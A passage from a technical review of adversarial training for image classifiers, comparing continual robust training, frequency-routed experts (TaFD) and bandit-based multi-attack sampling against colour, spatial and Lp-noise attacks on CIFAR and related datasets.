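No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a GAT network on a held-out attack family such as ReColorAdv, StAdv, texture transfer or generator edits. Xie and colleagues don't mention GAT in their 2026 review of defences against several attacks. GAT networks might well resist ReColorAdv, because they begin with L∞ training, which protects against it.

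### Adding attacks as they appear

GAT's designers must know every attack before training begins. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that new attacks will appear after a model is deployed. For example, a company might deploy a classifier that resists L2 noise before someone publishes StAdv. The company then wants to update its network quickly without losing robustness to L2 noise.

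The paper sets two limits on the loss under the worst known attack. The looser limit applies for a grace period after a new attack appears, and the stricter one applies once the defender has had time to respond. Training from scratch on all known attacks might meet the stricter limit but could take too long. Continual robust training therefore trains the model once on the first attack and then fine-tunes it briefly whenever another appears.

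The simplest way to choose pictures for fine-tuning is to use only those made with the new attack. Another is to run every known attack on each picture and train on the worst result, which takes longer as the list of attacks grows. Croce and Hein's method picks one known attack per batch, choosing those with a high recent loss more often, so training time stays nearly constant.

### A bound on the loss gap

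Dai and colleagues ask how much worse a network can do against one attack than against another. Let $h(x)$ be the network's logits, the raw class scores before it converts them into probabilities. Let $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ be the versions of picture $x$ that two attacks allow. The furthest that attack $k$ can move the logits is

$$d_k(x)=\max_{z\in C_k(x)}\|h(z)-h(x)\|_2.$$

Let $\mathcal L_1$ and $\mathcal L_2$ be the expected losses under the two attacks, with $\mathcal L_1\ge\mathcal L_2$. For $n$ independently drawn pictures, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

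$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+D.$$

$M_1$ is an upper bound on how fast the loss can change with the logits, and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. The term $D=M_2\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/(2n)}$ allows for sampling error. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, $D$ is about 1.4% of $M_2$.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The logits of two attacked versions of a picture can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the clean picture's logits, so if both distances are small, the two losses must be close. The same sum bounds the gap between the clean loss and the loss when the attacker picks whichever of the two attacks gives the higher loss. Unlike the 2022 bound based on variation, this one doesn't require one attack's set of pictures to contain the other's.

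This suggests a penalty on the distance between clean and attacked logits. Dai and colleagues call it adversarial L2 regularization and add it to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}}=\mathcal L+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}d(x_i).$$

Here $m$ is the number of training pictures, $d$ is the distance defined above for the attack in use, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty resembles TRADES but measures the distance between logits instead of the difference between predicted probabilities. To save time, the search for the most distant logits takes one gradient step, while the attack in the main loss takes ten.

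The bound motivates the penalty but doesn't guarantee it will work. Training on one attack directly reduces only that attack's term in the sum, so a held-out attack could still change the logits a lot. The theorem also assumes a loss that has a maximum and changes gradually. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no maximum, and the error rate jumps when a prediction changes. The bound compares two attacks on one network, so it doesn't limit how much robustness fine-tuning can remove.

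As Dai and colleagues fine-tuned an L2-trained network on L2 noise and StAdv, the logit distances and the gap between clean and attacked loss grew together. Both stayed lower with the penalty.

### What the network forgets

The main experiment trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with L2 noise, then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on each of StAdv, L∞ noise and ReColorAdv in turn. The table shows results for fine-tuning on the new attack alone, where forgetting is easiest to see. Numbers in italics are for attacks not yet used in training. Union accuracy covers only the attacks used up to that stage.

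| Latest attack and method | Clean | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColorAdv | Union, known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, no penalty | 91.2% | 69.7% | *2.1%* | *28.4%* | *44.9%* | 69.7% |
| L2, penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | *48.2%* | *34.0%* | *65.5%* | 69.8% |
| StAdv, no penalty | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | *6.1%* | *42.0%* | 41.1% |
| StAdv, penalty | 87.2% | 62.2% | 61.5% | *21.4%* | *70.9%* | 55.0% |
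| L∞, no penalty | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | *63.5%* | 8.0% |
| L∞, penalty | 88.7% | 69.2% | 47.3% | 42.1% | *68.6%* | 36.7% |
| ReColorAdv, no penalty | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| ReColorAdv, penalty | 90.5% | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |

Without the penalty, training on StAdv lowered the network's L2 accuracy by 24 points. L∞ training then restored that accuracy but lowered StAdv accuracy by 43 points, as the poor transfer between noise and spatial changes in earlier studies would suggest. With the penalty, these two losses were 8 and 14 points.

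The penalty didn't help in the last step. Fine-tuning on ReColorAdv lowered L∞ accuracy by 12 points without the penalty and by nearly 15 with it. The step also achieved little, because L2 and L∞ training had already made the network resistant to ReColorAdv. With the penalty, fine-tuning raised accuracy against ReColorAdv only from 68.6% to 69.3%. This is the familiar one-way transfer, and it suggests that a defender should test the network against a new attack before training on it.

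Continuing to train on earlier attacks prevented much of the forgetting. With Croce and Hein's sampling and no penalty, the final network scored 44.8% against StAdv, compared with 3.9% after training on each new attack alone. Adding the penalty raised this to 58.5%.

### Union accuracy and training time

By the end of the sequence, the network had trained on all four attacks, so these scores measure robustness to trained attacks.

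| Method | Clean | Average of four attacks | Union | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no penalty | 86.6% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| Sampling, penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
| Worst known attack, no penalty | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| From scratch on the worst attack | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

Adding the penalty to the sampling method raised union accuracy by 5.5 points. Fine-tuning on the worst known attack without the penalty took the same total time and reached slightly higher union accuracy, but its clean accuracy was four points lower. The penalty's main advantage is that later updates are faster, which matters to a defender who has to respond quickly. The last update took 3.4 hours with sampling and the penalty, and 8.5 hours with the worst-attack method.

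The order of the attacks changed the result. When training began with L∞ noise and continued with StAdv, ReColorAdv and L2 noise, sampling reached a union accuracy of 37.2% without the penalty and 38.2% with it. Fine-tuning on the worst known attack reached 41.5% without the penalty, which was higher than training from scratch achieved. L∞ noise therefore seems a better starting point than L2 noise for this set of attacks, and the penalty improves accuracy less when training starts with L∞ noise.

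On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty raised the final union accuracy from 36.3% to 42.6%, but training from scratch reached 55.3%. On CIFAR-100, the penalty generally did not improve results. Dai and colleagues say it remains unclear whether fine-tuning or training from scratch is better.

### Robustness to attacks not yet seen

The largest gains in the experiment were against held-out attacks. For networks trained on L2 noise alone, the penalty raised accuracy against StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2% and against ReColorAdv from 44.9% to 65.5%. After the StAdv step, the network with the penalty scored 70.9% against ReColorAdv, compared with 51.1% for the best method without it.

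Weak tests may account for part of these gains. Dai and colleagues measured Lp robustness with AutoAttack but ran StAdv and ReColorAdv for only 20 steps. Laidlaw and Feizi had used 300, and even 100 steps made one of their networks look more robust than it was. The penalty flattens the network's response near each picture, which could make a short gradient search less effective. The gain from the penalty was under 6 points against L∞ noise, the held-out attack tested with AutoAttack. Longer StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks with several random starts would show how much of the larger gains is real.

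A separate experiment used a weaker penalty ($\lambda=0.5$ instead of 1) and tested L2-trained networks on twelve attacks. Eight of the attacks, including snow, elastic deformation and a kaleidoscope pattern, came from the benchmark by Kang and colleagues.

| Addition to L2 training | Clean | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Average of twelve | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 70.0% | 0.8% | 33.7% | 44.3% | 0.1% |
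| Penalty on attacked logits | 89.6% | 70.3% | 17.4% | 51.0% | 48.9% | 5.9% |
| Penalty on randomly perturbed logits | 88.3% | 66.7% | 26.2% | 60.2% | 49.2% | 6.2% |

The average rose by less than five points, and an attacker who could choose among all twelve attacks would still succeed on about 94% of images. The penalty on attacked logits did not affect the L2-trained network's accuracy against L2 attacks. Random noise, which needs no search, gave at least as much protection against StAdv and ReColorAdv but lowered L2 accuracy by more than 3 points.

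In the results without a penalty, L2 training scored 33.7% against ReColorAdv. It scored 44.9% in the main experiment, with the same attack limits. Because scores can vary this much, differences of a few points between methods may mean little.

The penalty on random noise was useful only in the initial training. When Dai and colleagues added it during fine-tuning, in tests on 144 pairings of a first and a second attack on Imagenette, it lowered union accuracy for many of the pairs. Adding the penalty on attacked logits during fine-tuning generally raised union accuracy, by up to 8.7 points, though it often lowered clean accuracy.

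## Why training on colour and Lp attacks together causes conflict

GAT reduced networks' robustness to L∞ noise. Xie and colleagues call this kind of loss negative transfer and explain it geometrically. They argue that a classifier that ignores colour has to react more strongly to everything else, including noise. Their remedy, Threat-aware Frequency Decoupling (TaFD), sends images through different parts of the network depending on how an attacker seems to have altered them.

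### The input gradient and its colour part

The analysis starts from the input gradient,

$$g(x)=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),$$

a list with one number for each channel of each pixel. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that channel's value increases. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\langle g,\delta\rangle$, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The most harmful noise of Lp size $\varepsilon$ therefore raises it by about

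$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\langle g,\delta\rangle=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

For L2 noise, $q$ is also 2, so the damage is proportional to the gradient's ordinary length. For L∞ noise, $q$ is 1, so the damage is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

A colour attacker has less choice. Let $T_\gamma$ be a recolouring with settings $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_m$ that leaves the picture unchanged when every setting is zero. The local colour directions are

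$$v_i(x)=\frac{\partial T_\gamma(x)}{\partial\gamma_i}\Big|_{\gamma=0}.$$

Each direction is a list of how fast every pixel value changes as one setting moves away from zero. A hue shift has a single direction. With hue measured in degrees, a pure red pixel contributes the entries 0, 4.25 and 0 for red, green and blue.

All combinations of these directions form the colour subspace $V_c(x)$. A small colour change of Lp size $\eta$ that stays in this subspace can raise the loss by about $\eta\,\|g\|_{q;V_c}$, where

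$$\|g\|_{q;V_c}=\max\{\langle g,z\rangle : z\in V_c(x),\ \|z\|_p\le 1\}.$$

In the L2 case, this is the length of the gradient's colour part, which is its projection onto the colour subspace. A network is colour-invariant at $x$, to first order, if the colour part is zero.

A zero gradient would make a network immune to small changes of both kinds, but the network would then ignore its input. Xie and colleagues rule this out with a margin condition:

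$$\langle g(x),u(x)\rangle\ge C(x)>0.$$

The vector $u$ is a direction in pixel space that matters for the task, such as a change that makes a cat look more like a dog. The condition requires the loss to change at a rate of at least $C$ along that direction.

### The cost of ignoring colour

Hölder's inequality states that $\langle g,u\rangle$ cannot exceed $\|g\|_q\|u\|_p$. Combined with the margin condition, it gives

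$$\|g\|_q\ge\frac{C}{\|u\|_p},$$

and some gradient reaches this minimum.

Now suppose that the network is fully colour-invariant, so that $\langle g,z\rangle=0$ for every $z$ in the colour subspace. Subtracting any such $z$ from $u$ leaves the product unchanged:

$$C\le\langle g,u\rangle=\langle g,u-z\rangle\le\|g\|_q\,\|u-z\|_p.$$

The bound is tightest when $z$ is the point of the colour subspace closest to $u$. It then becomes

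$$\|g\|_q\ge\frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}_p(u,V_c)}.$$

If the task direction lies partly in the colour subspace, its distance from that subspace is less than its length. Colour invariance then strictly increases the smallest possible gradient, and so increases the damage that small noise can do.

An image with only two numbers shows the effect. Let colour changes move only the first number, let the task direction be $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and set the margin to 1. If the gradient is $(a,b)$, the margin condition is $0.6a+0.8b\ge1$. The shortest gradient that meets it is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, with length 1. Colour invariance forces $a$ to be zero, so $b$ must be at least $1/0.8=1.25$. L2 noise of size $\varepsilon$ can then raise the loss by $1.25\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

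| Colour part $a$ | Other part $b$ | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.025 | 1.07 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares no invariance with exact invariance, but a real network can be partly invariant. In the example, halving the colour part of the gradient lengthens the whole gradient by only 7%, while removing that part entirely lengthens it by 25%.

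Joint training can itself lead to exact invariance. In this example, training that adds the two worst-case losses would minimise $\varepsilon\sqrt{a^2+b^2}+\eta|a|$. Close to $a=0$, removing a little more of the colour part lengthens the gradient by three quarters of the amount removed. Exact invariance therefore minimises this sum whenever $\eta$ is at least $0.75\varepsilon$, and colour attacks usually make larger changes than noise attacks.

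The size of the effect is unknown for real pictures. In the L2 case, if a share $s$ of the squared length of $u$ lies in the colour subspace, invariance multiplies the smallest gradient by $1/\sqrt{1-s}$. The example has $s=0.36$. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 numbers, and ACE with 64 pieces per channel has at most 189 independent directions, so a randomly chosen task direction would have a share of about 6%, which would increase the smallest gradient by about 3%. A hue shift has only one direction, so the increase would be about 0.02%. Xie and colleagues do not measure the true share, but it could be much higher, because task directions are not random and colour matters a great deal for telling a lemon from a lime.

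The margin condition is also questionable because it applies to the gradient of the loss. With cross-entropy, that gradient shrinks towards zero as a network becomes confident in the right answer, so it could fall below any fixed margin while the network still used the feature. The theorem needs the condition to hold only for some pictures, but the shrinking gradient makes it harder to say how much of the dataset the conflict affects.

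The theorem also compares the best gradients a network could have, and a real network's gradients may be far from these. A gradient of $(3,\,4)$ easily meets the margin condition. Lp training could shrink it to $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which would also cut its colour part from 3 to 0.6.

Lp training can reduce colour sensitivity because the colour part of the gradient is never larger than the whole gradient. But reducing the colour part does not necessarily reduce the rest. For example, a network with gradient $(0,\,5)$ is colour-invariant but five times as sensitive to noise as it needs to be. This fits the one-way transfer between L∞ noise and ReColorAdv, whose colour changes are fairly small.

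Xie and colleagues say that colour training harms Lp robustness and that Lp training harms colour robustness. For the second claim, their argument shows only that some colour sensitivity remains after Lp training, not that it increases. Their analysis is also first-order, so we can infer little from it about large hue shifts.

### Sorting attacks by frequency

TaFD relies on differences in spatial frequency, which is how rapidly values vary across a picture. Lp noise can push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, and Xie and colleagues find that its energy is concentrated at higher frequencies. ACE changes the colour of neighbouring pixels similarly across whole regions, so most of its changes are at low frequencies.

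To see whether this holds more widely, the team compared perturbations from five attacks: L∞ noise, L2 noise, ACE, StAdv and GPGD (which alters a picture through a generative model). They plotted the perturbations with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The attacks largely overlapped when plotted by pixel changes but formed five separate clusters when plotted by frequencies.

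The plot makes the task look easier than it is. t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and the points represent perturbations separated from their images. A deployed network receives only the altered image, so it can't subtract the original to isolate the perturbation.

TaFD trains on pictures labelled with the attack that produced each one. It measures how each picture's energy divides between low, middle and high frequencies, separately for brightness and colour, and records the dominant hue in each band. It keeps a running average of these measurements for each attack. Every 50 training steps, it uses K-means clustering to sort the averages into six groups. K-means numbers the groups arbitrarily each time, so TaFD uses the Hungarian algorithm to match the new groups to the previous ones. A small convolutional network learns to predict the group from the picture alone.

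The prediction controls a special layer at the network's entrance and at the start of each later stage. For a picture in group $k$, with incoming features $X$, the layer computes

$$Y=\mathrm{Conv}(X)+E_k\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(M_k\odot\mathcal F(X))\big).$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform, and $M_k$ is a learned mask that gives each frequency a weight between 0 and 1. $E_k$, which Xie and colleagues call an expert, is a convolution used only for group $k$, while $\mathrm{Conv}$ is an ordinary convolution shared by all groups. A training picture updates only its own group's expert, so colour attacks can't change the noise expert, though they can still change the shared convolution and the rest of the network.

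The main experiment has seven attacks and six groups. If every group is used, only two attacks share a group, so TaFD trains nearly one expert per attack.

### Seven attacks on one network

Xie and colleagues trained networks on L∞ noise, L2 noise and five colour attacks: ACE, ReColorAdv, the hue and saturation attack, ALA (which changes lightness) and RetouchUAA (which imitates photo retouching). They made seven training pictures from each clean picture, one per attack. The simplest comparison method, which Tramèr and Boneh proposed, averages the losses on all seven.

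Two more elaborate methods received the same training pictures. *RAMP* was designed for Lp attacks and concentrates on a pair of attacks that conflict, $q$ and $r$. Its fine-tuning loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\max}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The first term is the larger of the two attacks' losses. The second penalises any difference between the network's predictions under attacks $q$ and $r$, on pictures it classifies correctly under $q$. This is meant to preserve robustness to $q$ while the network learns to resist $r$. RAMP also combines the parameter updates from adversarial training with useful parts of the updates from ordinary training.

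*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) introduces MNG, which trains a generator to add noise that lowers the classifier's error on several attacks. MNG also trains the classifier to give consistent labels across those attacks.

Each cell below gives accuracy against L∞ noise, then against ACE. MobileViT is a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer.

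| Dataset and network | Averaging | RAMP | MNG | TaFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 7.3% / 30.3% | 25.5% / 2.9% | 4.7% / 30.3% | 13.6% / 37.4% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileViT | 17.8% / 13.0% | 21.3% / 3.2% | 19.1% / 13.9% | 22.4% / 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 26.0% / 61.6% | 3.3% / 38.4% | 1.7% / 60.2% | 34.4% / 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileViT | 38.9% / 35.9% | 35.8% / 4.6% | 40.1% / 40.0% | 40.8% / 52.6% |
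| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 3.6% / 12.1% | 11.7% / 1.6% | 4.4% / 13.7% | 6.3% / 5.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileViT | 4.4% / 6.8% | 9.9% / 0.8% | 4.2% / 7.7% | 7.5% / 16.4% |

The conflict is clearest on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-34. RAMP scored 25.5% against L∞ noise, the same as a network trained on that noise alone, but had almost no robustness to ACE. Averaging and MNG did well against ACE, but against noise they scored about 18 and 21 points below the noise-only network. TaFD did better than both on each attack, though it was still 12 points below the noise-only network on noise.

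RAMP's network scored 14.4% against ReColorAdv, close to the 16.7% from averaging. Much like an Lp-trained network, it had some resistance to small recolourings and hardly any to large ones.

On CIFAR-10, RAMP's pattern reversed with the ResNet-34, which scored 3.3% against noise and 38.4% against ACE. With MobileViT, RAMP again scored higher against noise than against ACE. The theorem can't explain this difference between the two networks, because it depends on the pictures, the attacks and the task but not on the architecture.

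MNG's results were just as erratic. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 trained with MNG scored 1.7% against L∞ noise when trained on the seven attacks, but 39.9% in a second experiment that used five (the two kinds of noise, ACE, StAdv and GPGD). Some of these failures probably come from unstable training or poorly chosen settings. Xie and colleagues give a single score for each case, so it isn't clear how much the scores would vary between runs.

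The mix of attacks may also explain part of the loss from averaging. Five of the seven attacks change colour, so colour has five sevenths of the weight in the average. That weighting would probably make a network somewhat less robust to noise even if the two kinds of robustness were fully compatible. Repeating the experiment with half the weight on each family would separate the two effects.

TaFD had the highest average robust accuracy over all seven attacks in five of the six cases. It reached 31.9% with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, compared with 25.6% for averaging. Its largest lead was 11.3 points, with MobileViT on CIFAR-10.

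The exception was the ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes whose pictures the team shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. MNG averaged 14.1% there, simple averaging 13.5% and TaFD 12.2%. TaFD did better than both against L∞ noise but scored less than half as much as either against ACE. The same architecture with TaFD scored 15.0% against ACE in the five-attack experiment, compared with 5.8% here, so the low score doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of the method on this dataset. TaFD had the highest average in all six cases of the five-attack experiment, by 4.3 to 10.7 points.

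Union accuracy would be lower for every method. Xie and colleagues don't report it, but it can't exceed a network's accuracy on its worst attack. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet-34, it is therefore at most 13.6% for TaFD, 7.3% for averaging and 1.8% for RAMP.

The comparison also includes PUAT, from *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability* (2023), which trains on adversarial images made by a system of generative networks. PUAT used its own training procedure and did not train on the colour attacks, so its scores can't be used to judge conflict in joint training. They do measure transfer, and there was very little. PUAT's CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 scored 25.5% against L∞ noise, 7.1% against ReColorAdv, 3.5% against hue and saturation shifts and 1.2% against ACE.

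All the main results for TaFD concern attacks used in training. An unfamiliar attack would go to whichever expert the small network selected, and none of the experiments shows how well that works.

The tests also ran the colour attacks for ten steps, the same number as in training. Xie and colleagues note that these attacks have no explicit limits on perturbation size, so the number and size of the steps partly determine how far the colours can move. More steps could therefore make the changes larger as well as improve the search. An attack with a fixed limit, such as ReColorAdv in its original form, could easily be tested with more steps. Tests with more steps had already exposed the weakness of Laidlaw and Feizi's jointly trained network.

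### How much the frequencies contribute

Xie and colleagues removed parts of TaFD one at a time and retrained the CIFAR-100 ResNet-34.

| Version | L∞ noise | L2 noise | ACE | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TaFD | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| Experts without frequency masks | 15.1% | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.4% |
| No groups, one path for all pictures | 10.0% | 25.8% | 28.5% | 26.0% |
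| Groups without stable numbering | 11.1% | 27.3% | 16.0% | 18.1% |

With a single path for all pictures, the network did about as well as simple averaging. Full TaFD scored 5.9 points higher than this single-path version. Separate experts without masks accounted for 3.4 of those points, and the masks added the other 2.5. More than half of the masks' gain came from better accuracy against L2 noise, but they slightly lowered accuracy against L∞ noise.

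Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving different attacks their own parameters. Even two groups raised the average from 26.0% to 29.7%. TaFD still uses frequency to form the groups in the version without masks. A useful comparison would train one expert per attack, using the known attack labels and no frequency features.

If the group numbers change during training, the network keeps routing pictures to the wrong experts and does much worse than a network with no experts.

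### Attacking the router

Routing makes the defence harder to test. A tiny change to a picture usually leaves it in the same group, but occasionally switches it abruptly to another expert. The choice of expert therefore provides no useful gradient, so a gradient-based attack may miss harmful pictures.

Xie and colleagues address this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the network with its real routing, but computes gradients as if the hard choice were a smooth weighted mixture of experts. If this approximation gives gradients that point the wrong way, the attack will be too weak and the measured robust accuracy too high.

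The team also designed an attack on the router. It is given the correct group for each picture and is optimised both to make the classifier err and to make the router pick the wrong group. A weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{atk}}$ sets the importance of the second goal. As the weight increased to 10, the router's accuracy fell almost to zero on L∞ noise and ReColorAdv but stayed high on ALA, whose lightness changes are confined to low frequencies. The classifier's robust accuracy did not fall for any of the seven attacks.

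Xie and colleagues argue that noise must take on the frequencies of another kind of attack to fool the router, so the expert that receives it can handle it. They also argue that fooling the router competes with causing misclassification, so the attack makes less progress towards misclassification. Accuracy against ALA rose even though the router still recognised the attack, which fits the second explanation.

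This test shows that one way of attacking the router fails, but not that the defence is secure, because an attack that gets weaker as its second goal gains weight is a poor search for the worst case. A stronger test would, for each of the six experts, search for pictures that the expert gets wrong and keep only those that the router sends to that expert. A grid search over hue and saturation would be a further check.

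### Joint training with less conflict

Dai and colleagues provide counter-evidence. They trained networks from scratch on L2 noise, StAdv and L∞ noise, then trained new ones with ReColorAdv added. The table shows accuracy without and with ReColorAdv in training.

| Dataset and method | L∞ noise | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average loss | 42.4% → 42.0% | 62.4% → 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, largest loss | 38.2% → 41.7% | 55.9% → 65.1% |
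| CIFAR-10, random attack per batch | 42.1% → 35.0% | 63.6% → 68.4% |
| Imagenette, average loss | 50.6% → 50.4% | 67.0% → 75.9% |
| Imagenette, largest loss | 52.6% → 56.9% | 67.3% → 74.8% |
| Imagenette, random attack per batch | 49.5% → 47.3% | 66.1% → 74.9% |

When training used every attack on each picture, adding ReColorAdv lowered accuracy against L∞ noise by at most 0.4 points, and sometimes accuracy rose. Accuracy fell clearly only when training used one randomly chosen attack for each batch. In that setup, adding a fourth attack cuts the share of batches with L∞ noise from a third to a quarter, so accuracy may have dropped because fewer batches contained L∞ noise.

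With the average loss on CIFAR-10, accuracy against StAdv fell from 45.8% to 39.6%. The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to colour. In a similar comparison without L2 noise, adding ReColorAdv to training with the average loss raised L∞ accuracy from 30.1% to 39.5%, a gain that the colour attack is unlikely to explain.

In the continual-training results, fine-tuning on ReColorAdv alone reduced L∞ accuracy. A network can evidently learn both kinds of robustness together and still lose one if later training omits that attack.

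Several differences could explain why Xie and colleagues found so much more conflict than Dai and colleagues. Dai and colleagues used ReColorAdv, which changes colours less than ACE does, and it was one of their four attacks, whereas five of Xie and colleagues' seven were colour attacks. Dai and colleagues also used a wider network on CIFAR-10. Gradually raising the colour limit while keeping the weights and the network fixed would show which of these differences matters most.

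Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found only a mild trade-off when training on many more attacks. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, they fine-tuned networks on 21 attacks: three kinds of Lp noise and 18 semantic attacks, including a hue and saturation attack, fog, blur and elastic deformation. On CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned an L∞-trained network for ten epochs.

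Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), picks one attack per training step. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player must divide a limited number of pulls between machines with unknown payouts. The payout for attack $v$ is

$$R_v=R_v^{\mathrm{self}}+R_v^{\mathrm{tradeoff}}.$$

The first term measures how fast the loss on that attack has been falling. The second estimates whether training on it has helped or harmed robustness to the other attacks. CAS picks attacks with high rewards more often, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

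Joint fine-tuning raised average accuracy against L1, L2 and L∞ noise from 31.1% to 52.9%, and against the semantic attacks from 35.9% to 50.7%. Because the noise figure is an average, accuracy could still have fallen against L∞ noise, which the network had already trained on. Wang and colleagues also do not give a separate score for the hue and saturation attack.

They also raised the weight on each kind of noise from 1 to 12 while keeping each semantic attack at a weight of 1. This increased average noise accuracy from 50.4% to 53.2% and lowered average semantic accuracy from 53.0% to 49.2%. The two families compete, but the twelvefold change moved each average by less than four points.

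In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the L∞-trained network on one attack after another, for three epochs each, and measured how this affected robustness to the other attacks. Training on Lp noise improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to Lp noise. This resembles the one-way transfer seen with ReColorAdv, though the detailed results leave out the hue and saturation attack. Attacks within the Lp family also conflicted, since training on L2 noise reduced robustness to L∞ noise.

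Wang and colleagues explain these losses through the gradients that training follows, which are gradients with respect to the network's parameters. The theorem on colour invariance concerns gradients with respect to the picture, and it does not show that the parameter gradients of two attacks point in conflicting directions. Suppose that fine-tuning on one attack moves the parameters by $\Delta\theta$. Let $\mathcal R$ be the average loss over that attack and an earlier one, and let $\psi$ be the angle between the gradient of $\mathcal R$ and the gradient of the new attack's loss. To second order,

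$$\Delta\mathcal R\lesssim-\|\nabla\mathcal R\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi+\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\theta\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the steepest curvature of the average loss. If the angle is below 90 degrees, the average loss is sure to fall as long as

$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla\mathcal R\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

Long training on a single attack can exceed this limit even when the two attacks largely agree. Switching between attacks often keeps the parameters from moving too far in one direction. This may be why, in Dai and colleagues' experiments, joint training preserved L∞ robustness but fine-tuning on ReColorAdv alone did not.

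Removing the conflict between parameter gradients helps only slightly, which suggests that the conflict isn't the main obstacle. PCGrad, another method in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, removes the opposing component when two attacks' gradients point against each other, then updates the network. It beat simple averaging by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on SVHN. PCGrad and averaging both took about twenty times as long as CAS, which came within 0.3 points of PCGrad on all three datasets.

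PCGrad's small gains are consistent with the explanation that Xie and colleagues prefer, which is that no single set of parameters resists both attacks well. If they are right, adjusting the gradients can't solve the problem, but using separate experts might. However, PCGrad and TaFD have not been tested against the same attacks on the same network.

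## Loss of clean accuracy, and whether models stop using colour or texture

Training on altered images usually lowers clean accuracy, but the size of the drop varies widely between studies. Some of the loss may occur because the model has stopped using colour or texture altogether.

### Clean accuracy before and after training

The results below are for CIFAR-10, except those from Lin and colleagues, who used reconstructed ImageNet pictures. The last column gives clean accuracy after L∞ training in the same study.

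| Study | Training attack | Before | After | L∞ training instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Random colour shifts | 93.6% | 89.9% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | ACE | 95.6% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| Laidlaw and Feizi | ReColorAdv | 92.2% | 88.7% | 84.8% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | ReColorAdv | 94.8% | 93.4% | 86.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Style attack | 92.1% | 82.4% | 78.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | tAdv | 92.1% | 76.9% | 78.1% |
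| Hsiung and colleagues | GAT-f | 95.2% | 82.3% | 87.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | Latent edits | 74.7% | 78.1% | 73.3% |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the networks range from a small ResNet-32 to a much larger wide network and the attacks differ in strength. Laidlaw and Feizi started from an ordinary network and left half of every training batch unaltered, which helps to preserve clean accuracy. GAT started from an L∞-trained network, which had already lost about eight of the 13 points before semantic training began. The table therefore can't show that training on ACE inherently lowers clean accuracy more than training on ReColorAdv does.

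It is safer to compare each "after" figure with the L∞ figure beside it. Training on ReColorAdv reduced clean accuracy by less than half as much as L∞ training did in both studies, while training on ACE reduced it by almost as much.

A small loss of clean accuracy can also mean that the training failed to make the model robust. Laidlaw and Feizi trained one network on ReColorAdv, StAdv and L∞ noise combined. Its clean accuracy was 88.9%, higher than that of networks trained on L∞ noise alone or StAdv alone, but its accuracy against the combined attack was only 3.6%.

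Xie and colleagues don't report results for an undefended network, so readers can't calculate how much TaFD reduces clean accuracy. The nine methods they compared on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 had clean accuracies from 61.1% to 94.2%. TaFD reached 93.7%, the same as averaging the losses. With MobileViT, it reached 92.7%, compared with 84.5% for averaging.

In face recognition, Shapira and colleagues saw clean accuracy on LFW rise slightly after StyleAT, but only by one extra pair out of 216.

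### How to tell whether a model still uses a cue

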